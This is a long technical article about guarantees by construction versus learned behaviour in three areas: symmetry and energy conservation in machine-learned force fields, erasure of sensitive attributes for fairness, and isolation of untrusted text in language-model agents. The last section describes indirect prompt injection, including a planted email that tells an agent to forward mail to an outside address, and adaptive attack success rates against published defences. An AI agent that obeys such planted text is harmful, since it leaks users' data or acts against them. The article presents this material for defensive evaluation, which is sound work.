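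A single molecule in a vacuum behaved differently. With no outside force, its angular momentum should stay constant, but the model exerted a small twisting force that slowly turned the axis of its angular momentum. Such errors largely cancel in a liquid, where each molecule keeps turning and colliding with others, but they accumulate in a vacuum because nothing disturbs the motion. The single molecule was also far outside the training data, which probably made the asymmetry larger. Langer and colleagues point out that testing cannot rule out other cases with grossly unphysical results.

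Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues came to a similar conclusion for crystals in their 2026 study of unconstrained potentials. When they let a crystal relax to its lowest energy, its structure could end up very slightly distorted. This hardly affected the energy, but software that identifies a crystal's symmetry may need a looser tolerance to recognise it. Calculations of a crystal's vibrations often assume exact symmetry, so the user has to impose it on the structure first. An automated pipeline that does neither can classify the crystal differently because of a negligible numerical error.

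Abbott and colleagues found that increasing the size of PET lowered both its ordinary error and its asymmetry, and that the remaining asymmetry had little effect on most of the quantities they derived, such as infrared spectra. In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) recommend diagnosing which parts of a symmetry a model has failed to learn and building in only the minimum needed to correct those failures.

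### Forces that conserve energy

Errors in energy conservation matter much more than errors in symmetry. If forces are the gradient of an energy, moving the atoms around any closed loop takes no net work. A network can also predict forces directly, without differentiating an energy, which makes it two to three times faster to run, but then nothing guarantees that the work around a loop is zero.

Suppose a direct model gets the forces on a particle almost right but adds a slight swirl, (−0.01y, 0.01x). If the particle moves counterclockwise around a circle of radius 1, the swirl pushes it forward with a force of 0.01 at every point, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. Each lap adds 2π × 0.01 ≈ 0.063 units of energy, and a thousand laps add about 63.

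Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2025), in *The dark side of the forces*, measured this effect in simulations of liquid water. They first checked how far the forces were from being a gradient. If forces are a gradient, moving coordinate i changes force j at the same rate as moving coordinate j changes force i. In a direct version of PET, the part of the matrix of these effects that broke this rule was only 0.4% as large as the whole matrix. Yet in a simulation that should have conserved energy, the water heated up by about seven degrees per picosecond, or thousands of degrees in a nanosecond if it continued. ORB, a general-purpose model not trained on this water dataset, heated it ten times as fast.

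A thermostat, which adjusts the atoms' speeds to hold the temperature steady, can hide the problem. One that acted strongly on each atom separately kept the average temperature right but slowed diffusion by a factor of about five. Slow processes then take longer to sample, which cancels the speed advantage of direct forces. A thermostat that acted on all atoms together disturbed the motion less. With ORB, however, the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold, which an operator watching only the average temperature would miss because it was within about one degree of the 300 K target.

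A model can't learn conservation from augmentation the way it learns rotation, because conservation relates the force's derivatives to each other, and no transformed copy of a structure expresses that relation. A penalty could compare the derivatives, but for 30 atoms there are 4,005 pairs to compare, and calculating them all at each training step takes too much compute. Direct models have to learn conservation from similar structures in the data.

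The certification results show that rotational symmetry and conservation are separate properties. The last column below compares the force along one bond with the slope of the energy.

| Model | Rotation score | Conservation score |
|---|---|---|
| MACE-MPA-0 (medium) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PET-OAM-XL | 0.000 | 0.997 |
| eSEN-sm-direct | 0.932 | 0.006 |
| ORB-v3, gradient forces | 0.000 | 0.823 |
| ORB-v3, direct forces | 0.000 | 0.208 |

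The two ORB-v3 models share the same main network, so most of the difference between them probably comes from how they compute forces. The gradient version falls short of 1 partly because, for models that use 32-bit arithmetic, the test estimates slopes from energies at widely spaced points. Gradient forces can also fail in a real simulation if the energy isn't smooth. Hänseroth and Dreßler cite a model that drifted because it included only a limited number of neighbours, so its energy jumped slightly when one atom replaced another among them.

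The 2025 study proposes a hybrid that keeps most of the speed of direct forces without the drift. One network learns to produce both direct and gradient forces. The simulation uses direct forces at every step and, at every eighth step, also computes the gradient forces and corrects for the difference. In the water tests, the results were essentially indistinguishable from those of a simulation using only gradient forces, and the hybrid ran only about 20% slower than direct forces alone. Because the correction is intermittent, the hybrid has no exact guarantee, but it is a sensible compromise where a user can check it against a fully conservative run.

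Passing every such test doesn't make a model accurate. Hänseroth and Dreßler also scored the Lennard-Jones potential, a simple textbook formula for the forces between atoms. It scored 0.99 overall, higher than any of the 64 published models, although it describes real materials poorly.

### Does scale make built-in symmetry unnecessary?

AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, is the best-known case for learning symmetry. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. AlphaFold 2 had equivariance built in, and AlphaFold 3 replaced this with data augmentation. Its success shows that a leading scientific model can do without the constraint, but not that removing the constraint caused the improvement, since a new version usually changes many things at once.

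*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) is a controlled comparison of an ordinary transformer and an equivariant one, both trained to predict how colliding objects move. With little data, the equivariant model was far better, but augmentation closed the gap when the ordinary model could train on the same examples thousands of times. With unlimited data and equal computation, the equivariant model had about half the ordinary model's error at every compute budget tested.

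Halving the ordinary transformer's error takes about 13 times as many arithmetic operations, because on the curve fitted by Brehmer and colleagues, error falls in proportion to C^−0.268, where C is the number of operations. However, they calculated these counts theoretically, and two models with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time. The equivariant model's software was less efficient, so much of its advantage could disappear in practice. The experiments also stopped at 10¹⁹ operations, about a millionth of what the largest language models of the time used. The fitted curves would meet at around 10²⁷ operations, but their slopes are too uncertain to show whether the gap closes.

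Later work on atoms hasn't settled whether it's better to build in symmetry or learn it. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) compared models that build in symmetry to different degrees and found that how fast error falls with scale depends on the architecture. If so, a developer can't tell from a comparison at one size which design will do better at another. The 2026 study of unconstrained potentials found that they can be both more accurate and faster than constrained models on large datasets, though they often need more passes through the data to train from scratch.

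All of these results concern average error. Training at scale can make asymmetry small, but it can't prove that a model is symmetric. Hänseroth and Dreßler found that some models had learned mirror symmetry from large-scale training and others had not, and the amount of data alone didn't predict which ones had.

Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, compared exact and learned symmetry in a control loop, where each action affects the next input. A network predicted the results of possible actions, and a planner used these predictions to choose one. The control error in orientations missing from the training data was 1.000 times that in familiar ones with exact symmetry, and 1.071 times with an ordinary network trained on copies of the data in every orientation. The difference was statistically clear but came from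 only three training runs on small problems, and many applications could tolerate a 7% increase.

The exact result follows from a short proof. If y is the correct outcome and F(x) the prediction, turning the whole scene by g turns both, and the error becomes

‖ρ(g)F(x) − ρ(g)y‖ = ‖F(x) − y‖,

because a rotation preserves lengths. The weights don't appear in the argument, so ordinary training can't break it, although an adapter that bypasses the constrained layers can. The proof makes the error equal in all orientations, not small. In one of Wang's three-dimensional tests it was 0.43 everywhere, on a scale where always predicting "no change" scores 1.

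The planner must also have the same symmetry as the network. If it limits a push to between −1 and 1 along each of two axes, a diagonal push can have length 1.41, but a push along either axis can only have length 1. The robot will then behave differently when someone turns the table, even if its network is fully symmetric.

### Whether errors add up or cancel

A designer choosing between exact and learned symmetry should consider how small violations affect the application. If each step of a simulation has an error of 0.001 and the errors all have the same sign, they add up to 1,000 over a million steps. If the signs are random and independent, the total is typically about 1, because it grows with the square root of the number of steps.

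Running the same simulation ten times as long helps show which case applies. A drift that grows about tenfold comes from errors that add up, while roughly threefold growth is consistent with random errors. The run should include the least disturbed conditions in which the model will be used, such as the single water molecule, because collisions and thermostats can hide a drift.

Errors can also matter because a search can select for them. An attacker can try many orientations of an object and keep the one that fools the network. An optimizer looking for the design with the lowest predicted energy can accidentally select an orientation for which the prediction is too low. With exact symmetry, the network gives the same answer for every orientation, so changing the orientation can't expose an error.

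The choice can differ between properties of the same model. For a long simulation of a liquid at constant energy, learned rotational symmetry may be adequate, but the forces should come from an energy gradient or from a hybrid method checked against energy-gradient forces. For a quick first screening of thousands of candidate crystals, direct forces may be good enough if a conservative model rechecks the candidates that pass.

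## Leaving out a sensitive attribute or training a model to ignore it

Designers often leave race or sex out of a model's inputs so that its decisions won't depend on them. But a person's other details, such as job history or address, usually contain information about race and sex. This makes the guarantee much weaker than the one from giving a model only the distances between atoms, which contain no information about a molecule's orientation.

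### What leaving out an input guarantees

Let a be the attribute and x all the other inputs. A model that doesn't receive a computes f(x), so for every setting of the weights, every x and any two values a and a′,

output(x, a) = f(x) = output(x, a′).

If a model doesn't receive a sensitive attribute as input, changing only that attribute cannot change the output. This holds by construction and needs no special layers. It fails only if another input depends on the attribute, such as a form of address ("Ms") or a field that a program calculates from it.

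Leaving out a sensitive attribute does not make a model's decisions independent of it. Independence, also known as demographic parity, requires the same share of positive decisions in each group. Suppose 90% of one group and 10% of the other belong to a certain club, and the model is allowed to use club membership. If it approves all club members and no one else, the groups' approval rates differ by 80 percentage points. The model never receives the attribute, but club membership acts as a proxy for it.

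With only this feature, no model can produce a larger gap. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, use the general bound

gap ≤ 2B − 1,

where B is the best balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies in the two groups) that anyone could achieve when guessing the group from the permitted inputs. Here B is 0.9, so the bound is 0.8. The proof in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) turns the model itself into a guesser. If the model approves a share r₁ of group 1 and a smaller share r₀ of group 0, guess "group 1" for everyone it approves and "group 0" for everyone else. The balanced accuracy of these guesses is

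½(r₁ + 1 − r₀) = ½(1 + gap),

which can't be more than B.

Deleting the strongest proxy may not help much, because a model can combine weaker ones to predict the attribute more accurately. If three features each match the attribute 80% of the time, independently within each group, a majority vote among them matches it 89.6% of the time.

Networks also pick up such information when they don't need it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets, using data balanced so that race was no help with the task. An earlier algorithm had inferred the race labels from location and wording. A classifier could still predict race from the network's internal numbers with 64.5% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained networks to recognise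 gender using faces of a single race. An attacker could use these networks' internal numbers to tell four races apart with 61–62% accuracy, against 42.5% for always guessing the most common one.

### Training a network to hide the attribute

Adversarial representation learning tries to remove the attribute from those internal numbers. An encoder turns each input into a list of numbers, the representation. A task head predicts the desired outcome from the representation, and an adversary tries to predict the attribute from it. Each training step works as follows:

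1. The encoder computes the representation, and the task head and adversary make their predictions.
2. The training algorithm adjusts the task head and the adversary so that each predicts better.
3. The encoder receives the task head's gradient unchanged, but the adversary's gradient first passes through a gradient reversal layer, which multiplies it by −λ. The encoder therefore changes in the direction that makes the adversary worse.

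Suppose raising one encoder weight would increase the task loss at a rate of 0.3 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.5. With λ = 1, the encoder's gradient for that weight is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the algorithm raises the weight. Both losses go up, making the model a little less accurate at its task and the attribute harder for the adversary to predict.

In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, no better than chance. They then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker of the same design on the same data. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% in a further test on unseen tweets. The training had removed only some of the information, although the adversary's score suggested it had removed all of it. Larger adversaries, stronger gradient reversal and several adversaries at once all helped somewhat, but none removed all the information.

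An adversary's failure to guess the group during training proves little, because the bound on the gap depends on B, the accuracy of the best possible guesser. One adversary's accuracy shows only that B is at least that high. The training adversary is also at a disadvantage because the encoder keeps changing. For example, an encoder could store the group as +1 or −1 and swap the signs whenever the adversary had learned the code. The adversary would then be right about half the time on average, even though the stored number always revealed the group. A new attacker could easily learn the code once training ended and the code stopped changing.

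Song and Shmatikov tested the method on several tasks and also used new attackers with the same design as the training adversary. The table shows accuracy before and after adversarial training.

| Task | Hidden attribute | Task accuracy | Attacker's accuracy | Best constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face | Race | 90.4% → 90.2% | 62.2% → 53.3% | 42.5% |
| Gender from a face | Identity | 98.8% → 97.9% | 33.7% → 30.2% | 1.4% |
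| Indoor or outdoor scene | Exact type of scene | 91.4% → 90.8% | 31.0% → 12.6% | 1.4% |
| Age from a tweet | Author | 76.2% → 58.0% | 38.5% → 34.3% | 6.9% |

A more elaborate attack recovered much of what the training had hidden. The attacker trained a separate network to recognise race, then learned to translate the censored representation into that network's internal numbers. This raised the accuracy of inferring race from 53.3% to 59.4%. Stronger adversarial training didn't solve the problem, and it made race easier to infer. A different method, which penalises an estimate of how much information the representation contains, did better on scenes, where it reduced the attacker's accuracy to 2.3% and lowered task accuracy by only 1.6 points. But when the task was recognising people in photo albums, it reduced task accuracy from 77% to 30%.

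The same failure appears in recent work. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity while hiding other attributes of the samples. The adversary's loss rose and levelled off, which suggested that the attributes were hidden. Yet logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, could still recover considerable information about them. Paul and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have been too weak, or that some attributes were correlated with age, so hiding them fully would also make age harder to predict. In a test on language-model representations of medical records, *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) lowered the accuracy of recovering a patient's recorded gender only from 0.769 to 0.700. Adversarial training can teach a network to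 hide an attribute but doesn't guarantee that it will, and the adversary's own score is poor evidence that the attribute is hidden.

### Guarantees against particular attackers

Other methods offer a proof, but most of the proofs cover only some attackers. **Iterative nullspace projection**, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, is aimed at linear classifiers, which base their answer on a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. It trains a linear classifier with weights w to predict the attribute, then removes the part of every representation x that lies along w:

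x′ = x − (w·x / w·w)·w.

Now w·x′ = 0 for everyone, so this classifier gives everyone the same score. The program trains another classifier on what remains, removes its direction too, and repeats until linear classifiers do no better than guessing.

Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds to remove gender from word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still predicted it with 85.0% accuracy. Another non-linear classifier, a support vector machine with a common type of kernel, did no better than chance. An auditor who had tried only the support vector machine would have wrongly concluded that the information was gone.

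**Linear erasure** can be done in closed form, without repeated training. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a constant guess predicts the sensitive attribute at least as well as any linear predictor if and only if both groups have the same average representation. The "if" part has a short proof. With a convex loss, such as the one in logistic regression, replacing each person's score with their group's average never increases the average loss. If the groups have the same average representation, a linear predictor gives both the same average score, so a constant guess does at least as well.

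To make the averages equal, LEACE first rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction. It then computes

r(x) = x − (u·(x − μ))·u,

where μ is the overall average and u is a vector of length 1 pointing from one group's average to the other's. This moves both group averages to μ. Finally, LEACE reverses the rescaling. Of all linear erasures that achieve this, it changes the representation least.

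"No linear classifier can detect the attribute" overstates the guarantee, because equal group averages don't limit the gap in decision rates, even for a simple threshold. Suppose the representation is a single number, always 0 in group A and equally often −1 or 1 in group B. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression trained to predict the group learns to ignore the number. But a model that approves everyone above 0.5 approves half of group B and nobody in group A, and a network that checks whether the number is 0 identifies the group every time.

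In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well LEACE hides attributes in representations of celebrity photographs from four image models, using 85 pairs of a task and an attribute to hide. On the data used to fit the erasure, a linear attacker had an AUC of exactly 0.5, which is chance. On new photographs, linear attackers reached 0.54–0.55 on average, and small neural networks reached 0.86–0.90. *FairSplit* (2026), which splits a representation into a "fair" and a "sensitive" part, has the same weakness. Linear attackers scored 50–64% on the fair part of representations from one image model, but a neural network could recover the attribute in every setting tested.

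Removing an attribute so that no attacker can recover it is much harder. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, present a method aimed at non-linear attackers and measure how much useful information is lost as the erasure proceeds. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls the general problem largely open. One reason, raised in the LEACE paper, is that a representation could in principle contain the attribute in encrypted form, which nobody could find and remove in a reasonable time.

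**Restricting the representation to a few values** does cover every attacker. In FARE, a decision tree sorts people into a limited number of cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same representation. The best any attacker can do is to guess, for each cell, the group that is more likely to fall in it. Suppose there are three cells with these shares:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
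| Group 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Group 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The best balanced accuracy is ½(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4) = 0.6, so no model that uses only these cells can have a gap larger than 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. In practice, the designer has to estimate the shares from a sample, so Jovanović and colleagues add margins for sampling error, which gives a bound that holds with 95% confidence.

On a dataset of health records, one model trained on such a representation had a measured gap of 26.2 percentage points, below the certified limit of 39.1. The researchers trained 24 more models on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all stayed below the limit. On the datasets tested, the restriction lowered the best achievable accuracy by at most 1.5 points. But the certified limit can be much higher than the measured gap. In one test of reusing a representation for a new task,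 the limit was 73 points and the measured gap was at most 20.

The certificate holds for every value of the downstream model's weights, so whoever receives the representation can retrain that model without losing the guarantee. It assumes that the model has no other inputs and that the people it is applied to resemble the sample. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) describes a method that lets the user choose the largest permitted gap and the confidence level, and returns a representation only if it passes a statistical test. The test uses a trained adversary, so its bound is only as good as the adversary's approximation to the best possible attacker.

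### The cost of equal decision rates

Even a perfect method has a cost if the groups differ in how often the true outcome is positive, known as the base rate. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that under demographic parity, the error rates e₀ and e₁ of the two groups satisfy

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|,

where p₀ and p₁ are the base rates. To see why, let d be the share of positive decisions, which is the same in both groups. If 50% of a group would repay a loan and the bank approves only 35% of the group, it must wrongly refuse at least 15%. In general, each group's error rate is at least the distance between its base rate and d, and the two distances add up to at least |p₀ − p₁|.

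If two groups have base rates of 50% and 20% and are approved at the same rate, their error rates must add up to at least 30%. Approving 35% of each group can give each an error rate of 15%. Approving 50% of each can leave the first group with no errors and the second with an error rate of 30%. If the second group makes up a tenth of applicants, the overall error rate is then only 3%, so overall accuracy would hide the second group's high error rate.

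The theorem defines an error as a decision that disagrees with the recorded outcome. If the records are biased, some decisions that count as errors may be correct.

An alternative requirement, equalized odds, compares only people with the same true outcome. For example, qualified applicants must have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so must unqualified ones. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, compared the two requirements on the task of predicting income from census records. The gap columns show how much the groups differ in decision rates and in equalized odds.

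| What the representation hides | AUC | Decision-rate gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| The attribute, across all people | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| The attribute, among people with the same outcome | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Hiding the attribute across all people nearly equalized the decision rates but made the errors more unequal than with no intervention. Hiding it only among people with the same outcome kept the errors much closer to equal and lost less accuracy. But this second method can make results worse for the better-served group without helping the other. It can also hide real differences, for example if one group's patients tend to have a more severe form of a disease.

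### What discrimination law asks for

The law has separate rules about using a sensitive attribute and about unequal outcomes. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids disparate treatment, which means employers may not treat people differently because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Leaving the attribute out of a model helps an employer comply with this rule, but deliberately choosing a proxy for it can still break the rule.

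The same statute covers disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral disadvantages one of these groups. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, but can still lose if it refuses a less discriminatory alternative. The rule therefore doesn't require equal decision rates. In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, but an order can't repeal the statute, and Title VII lets individuals sue. European Union law makes a similar distinction. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits indirect discrimination unless the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

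The law can prevent a designer from using a sensitive attribute to correct unequal outcomes. Title VII forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex. A correction that would satisfy a statistical definition of fairness may therefore be illegal in hiring.

### Choosing and auditing an approach

Withholding the attribute makes sense when the objection is to using it at all and the other inputs are relevant to the decision. To audit this choice, a tester should change the attribute in the original record, rerun the whole pipeline and check that the output is identical. Any difference means the information is reaching the output by another route. The tester should then compare decision rates and error rates between groups, which the first test doesn't measure. The audit requires keeping the attribute, where the law allows it,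 separately from the model's inputs.

Using the attribute is better when the same measurement means different things in different groups. The World Health Organization's threshold for anaemia is 13 grams of haemoglobin per decilitre of blood for men and 12 for women who aren't pregnant. A reading of 12.5 therefore indicates anaemia in a man but not in a woman. A model that receives only the reading has to give both the same answer, which will be wrong for one of them.

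A designer can also use the attribute to correct outcomes, for example by setting a separate cutoff for each group so that qualified people in every group have the same chance of approval. The audit should measure those chances on new data, with a margin for sampling error, and repeat the measurement as the population changes. Parikh and colleagues show that equal decision rates can become unequal when a group's base rate shifts, even if nothing else changes, including the model, whereas equalized odds still hold.

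Methods that hide the attribute in a representation are most useful when an organisation shares data with others whose models it can't control. Adversarial training, LEACE and FARE all need the attribute during fitting but not when the finished model runs. An auditor should train new models of several types, including neural networks, to predict the attribute from the frozen representation, and test them on people who weren't in the training data.

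The auditor should also test whether an attacker can recover the hidden attribute among people with the same true outcome, as a medical case from He and colleagues shows. They took representations of chest X-rays whose permitted use was detecting a collapsed lung, and applied LEACE to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. The edited representations passed two standard audits. A linear attacker did no better than chance on the data used for fitting, and an attack on new images had an AUC of 0.80, below the 0.89 achievable from the diagnosis alone. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still detect the tube with an AUC of 0.77.

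He and colleagues also tried a version of LEACE that equalizes the averages within each diagnosis. It leaked about as much to their attackers as the original, but lowered a linear model's AUC for the diagnosis by 0.04 instead of 0.18. Since neither version stops a neural network, they recommend legal and access controls wherever such attackers are a concern.

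## Limiting what untrusted text can influence in language models and agents

A model can't respond directly to an attribute it never receives. Similarly, a component of language models called the causal mask guarantees by construction that what the model computes at one position can't depend on any later token. Assistants that read email need a guarantee that a stranger's text can't make them act, but no mask inside the model provides one.

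### What the causal mask guarantees

To compute attention's weighted average at position i, the model gives each position j a relevance score sᵢⱼ and converts the scores into weights:

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ).

The mask sets sᵢⱼ to −∞ whenever j is later than i. Since exp(−∞) is 0, later positions get a weight of exactly zero. If position 2 has scores of 2, 1 and 3 for the first three positions, it averages positions 1 and 2 with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the score of 3 has no effect.

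The proof for the whole network is by induction over the layers. Suppose that after some layer, the content at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The next attention step at position i combines only positions 1 to i, so its result depends only on tokens 1 to i. The feed-forward sublayers process each position separately, so they add no information from later tokens. Changing the tenth token therefore leaves the first nine outputs unchanged, whatever the trained weights.

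Suppose a prompt contains a user's request followed by an email. The mask prevents the email from changing how the model processes the request, but the model writes its reply last and can draw on both. A designer could extend the mask to hide the email from the reply, but then the model couldn't summarize the email. A mask only controls whether one position can attend to another. If the reply can attend to the email, the weights determine whether the model treats the email's text as information or follows it as instructions.

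### Prompt injection and trained resistance

Prompt injection uses text to make a language model depart from what its user or developer asked. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants the text in something the model will read, such as a web page. The danger is greatest for agents, which are language models connected to tools that send messages, move money or change files.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. Programmers solved SQL injection by setting the structure of the command before inserting the user's text. This works because SQL's grammar separates commands from data, but ordinary language has no such grammar, and models learn to follow instructions wherever they appear.

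Developers train models to distinguish instructions they should follow from untrusted text. Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to prioritize messages from more privileged sources, such as the developer. Structured-query training, used in StruQ, puts the request and the data in separate marked fields and fine-tunes the model to answer only the request. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods rely on the model to apply the boundary. The model's tendency to obey only the user is therefore learned, and later fine-tuning can weaken it.

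Trained defences have done much worse against attackers who adapt to them. Narisetty and colleagues summarize a study of twelve published defences, some based on training and others on prompts or filters. Most were originally reported to keep attack success near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They also cite tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, in coding environments, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred would succeed 99% of the time, so some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others. A low success rate for single attempts is still a poor guide to how often an attacker who can keep trying will succeed.

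### Separating the planner from the text

Other designs limit what can happen if the model obeys planted text. In the dual-model pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a planner model reads the user's request and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes how an ordinary program connects the two by storing the quarantined model's answer in a variable, which the planner can pass to a tool by name without seeing its content.

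In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues extended the pattern in a system called CaMeL. Its planner uses only the user's request to write a complete program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, such as a rule that a payment's recipient must not come from an outside document.

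*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, whose planner chooses one step at a time. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists its permitted readers. Anything computed from two pieces is untrusted if either piece is, and is available only to readers permitted to see both. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES hides the data in a variable, which keeps the planner's conversation trusted.

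### Tracing a planted instruction

Suppose a user asks a FIDES agent to summarize the three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague, Dana. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address.

1. **The planner calls the email tool.** The planted instruction can't influence this choice, because nothing has opened the email yet.
2. **The tool returns the emails.** The program labels their text untrusted, stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can't obey the instruction, because it never receives it.
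3. **The quarantined model writes a summary.** It reads the planted instruction and might obey it, although good training makes this unlikely. It can't forward anything, because it has no tools, but it could return a false or empty summary.
4. **The planner sends the summary to Dana.** The attacker can't change the recipient or add a second message, since both the call and the recipient come from the user's request. The body comes from untrusted text, and a typical policy allows that. If the quarantined model obeyed the attacker in the previous step, Dana receives the attacker's text.

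Everything described here as impossible remains impossible whatever the two models' weights are and however the email is worded. This is a property by construction of the whole system, provided the labels and the software are correct.

A request to add any proposed meeting to the calendar is harder, because the planner needs information from the emails before it can choose an action. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer, so the planner receives only one bit. An attacker can still cause a false yes and supply the details of a fake meeting, but can't pass the planner any other instruction. A strict policy would forbid even this one untrusted bit, so the designer has to decide that it is acceptable.

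### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, with planted instructions for testing attacks. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o and removed cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack and the number of successful attacks.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
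|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Label checks alone stop every attack but make many tasks impossible, because the first untrusted email makes the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES recovers some of these tasks by hiding data in variables, but fails at others because GPT-4o confuses variable names or makes unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Without the label checks, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, because the planner could open a variable and act on its contents.

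These attacks were fixed in advance. The broadest adaptive test is *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), which ran an automated attacker against ten defences on the banking, Slack and travel tasks. The attacker learns only whether its earlier attempts succeeded. In the table, PIGuard is a filter that deletes suspicious sentences. Progent uses a language model to write a list of permitted tool calls, which a program then enforces. ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive value in it came from untrusted text.

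| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | GPT-5.4-mini: tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 77.2% | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 73.7% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 66.7% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

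The filter looked perfect until the attacker adapted, but adaptation barely helped against CaMeL, Progent or ROPE. Several of the researchers also developed ROPE. CaMeL's 1.8% attack success rate came entirely from the travel tasks. This may be an artefact of scoring, because in CaMeL's own evaluation the benchmark counted an accurate quotation from a hotel review as a successful attack.

The table also shows that trained resistance has improved. Without any defence, the adaptive attacker succeeded 52.4% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, 8.7% against the newer GPT-5.4-mini and 1.8% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding CaMeL to Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered the attacker's success rate to 0.5%, but it also lowered task completion from 70.2% to 40.4%. That reduction in risk is too small to justify the lost task completion in a low-stakes assistant, but it may be worthwhile for an agent that moves money,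 because this attacker had only six rounds to improve each attack and a real one may have many more.

Narisetty and colleagues ran a smaller adaptive test of Progent, using a weak open model. Progent lowered the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and their adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. They acknowledge that the attack may have been weak. They work for a company that is building its own security tools on this kind of defence.

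### Why CaMeL's cost varies so much

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, against 84% without a defence. Other evaluations have found a much larger drop in task completion. When Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, it completed 66.7% with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the drop will probably shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Better models should make fewer planning errors, but they still can't complete tasks that the policy forbids.

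Garby and colleagues divided the 144 pairs of a banking task and an attack into two groups. In 97 pairs, the attack needs a tool that a plan for the user's task would never include, so planning before reading the untrusted text is generally enough to stop it. Only the other 47 pairs test whether the labels work. A high score on the benchmark is therefore mostly evidence that separating the planner from the text works.

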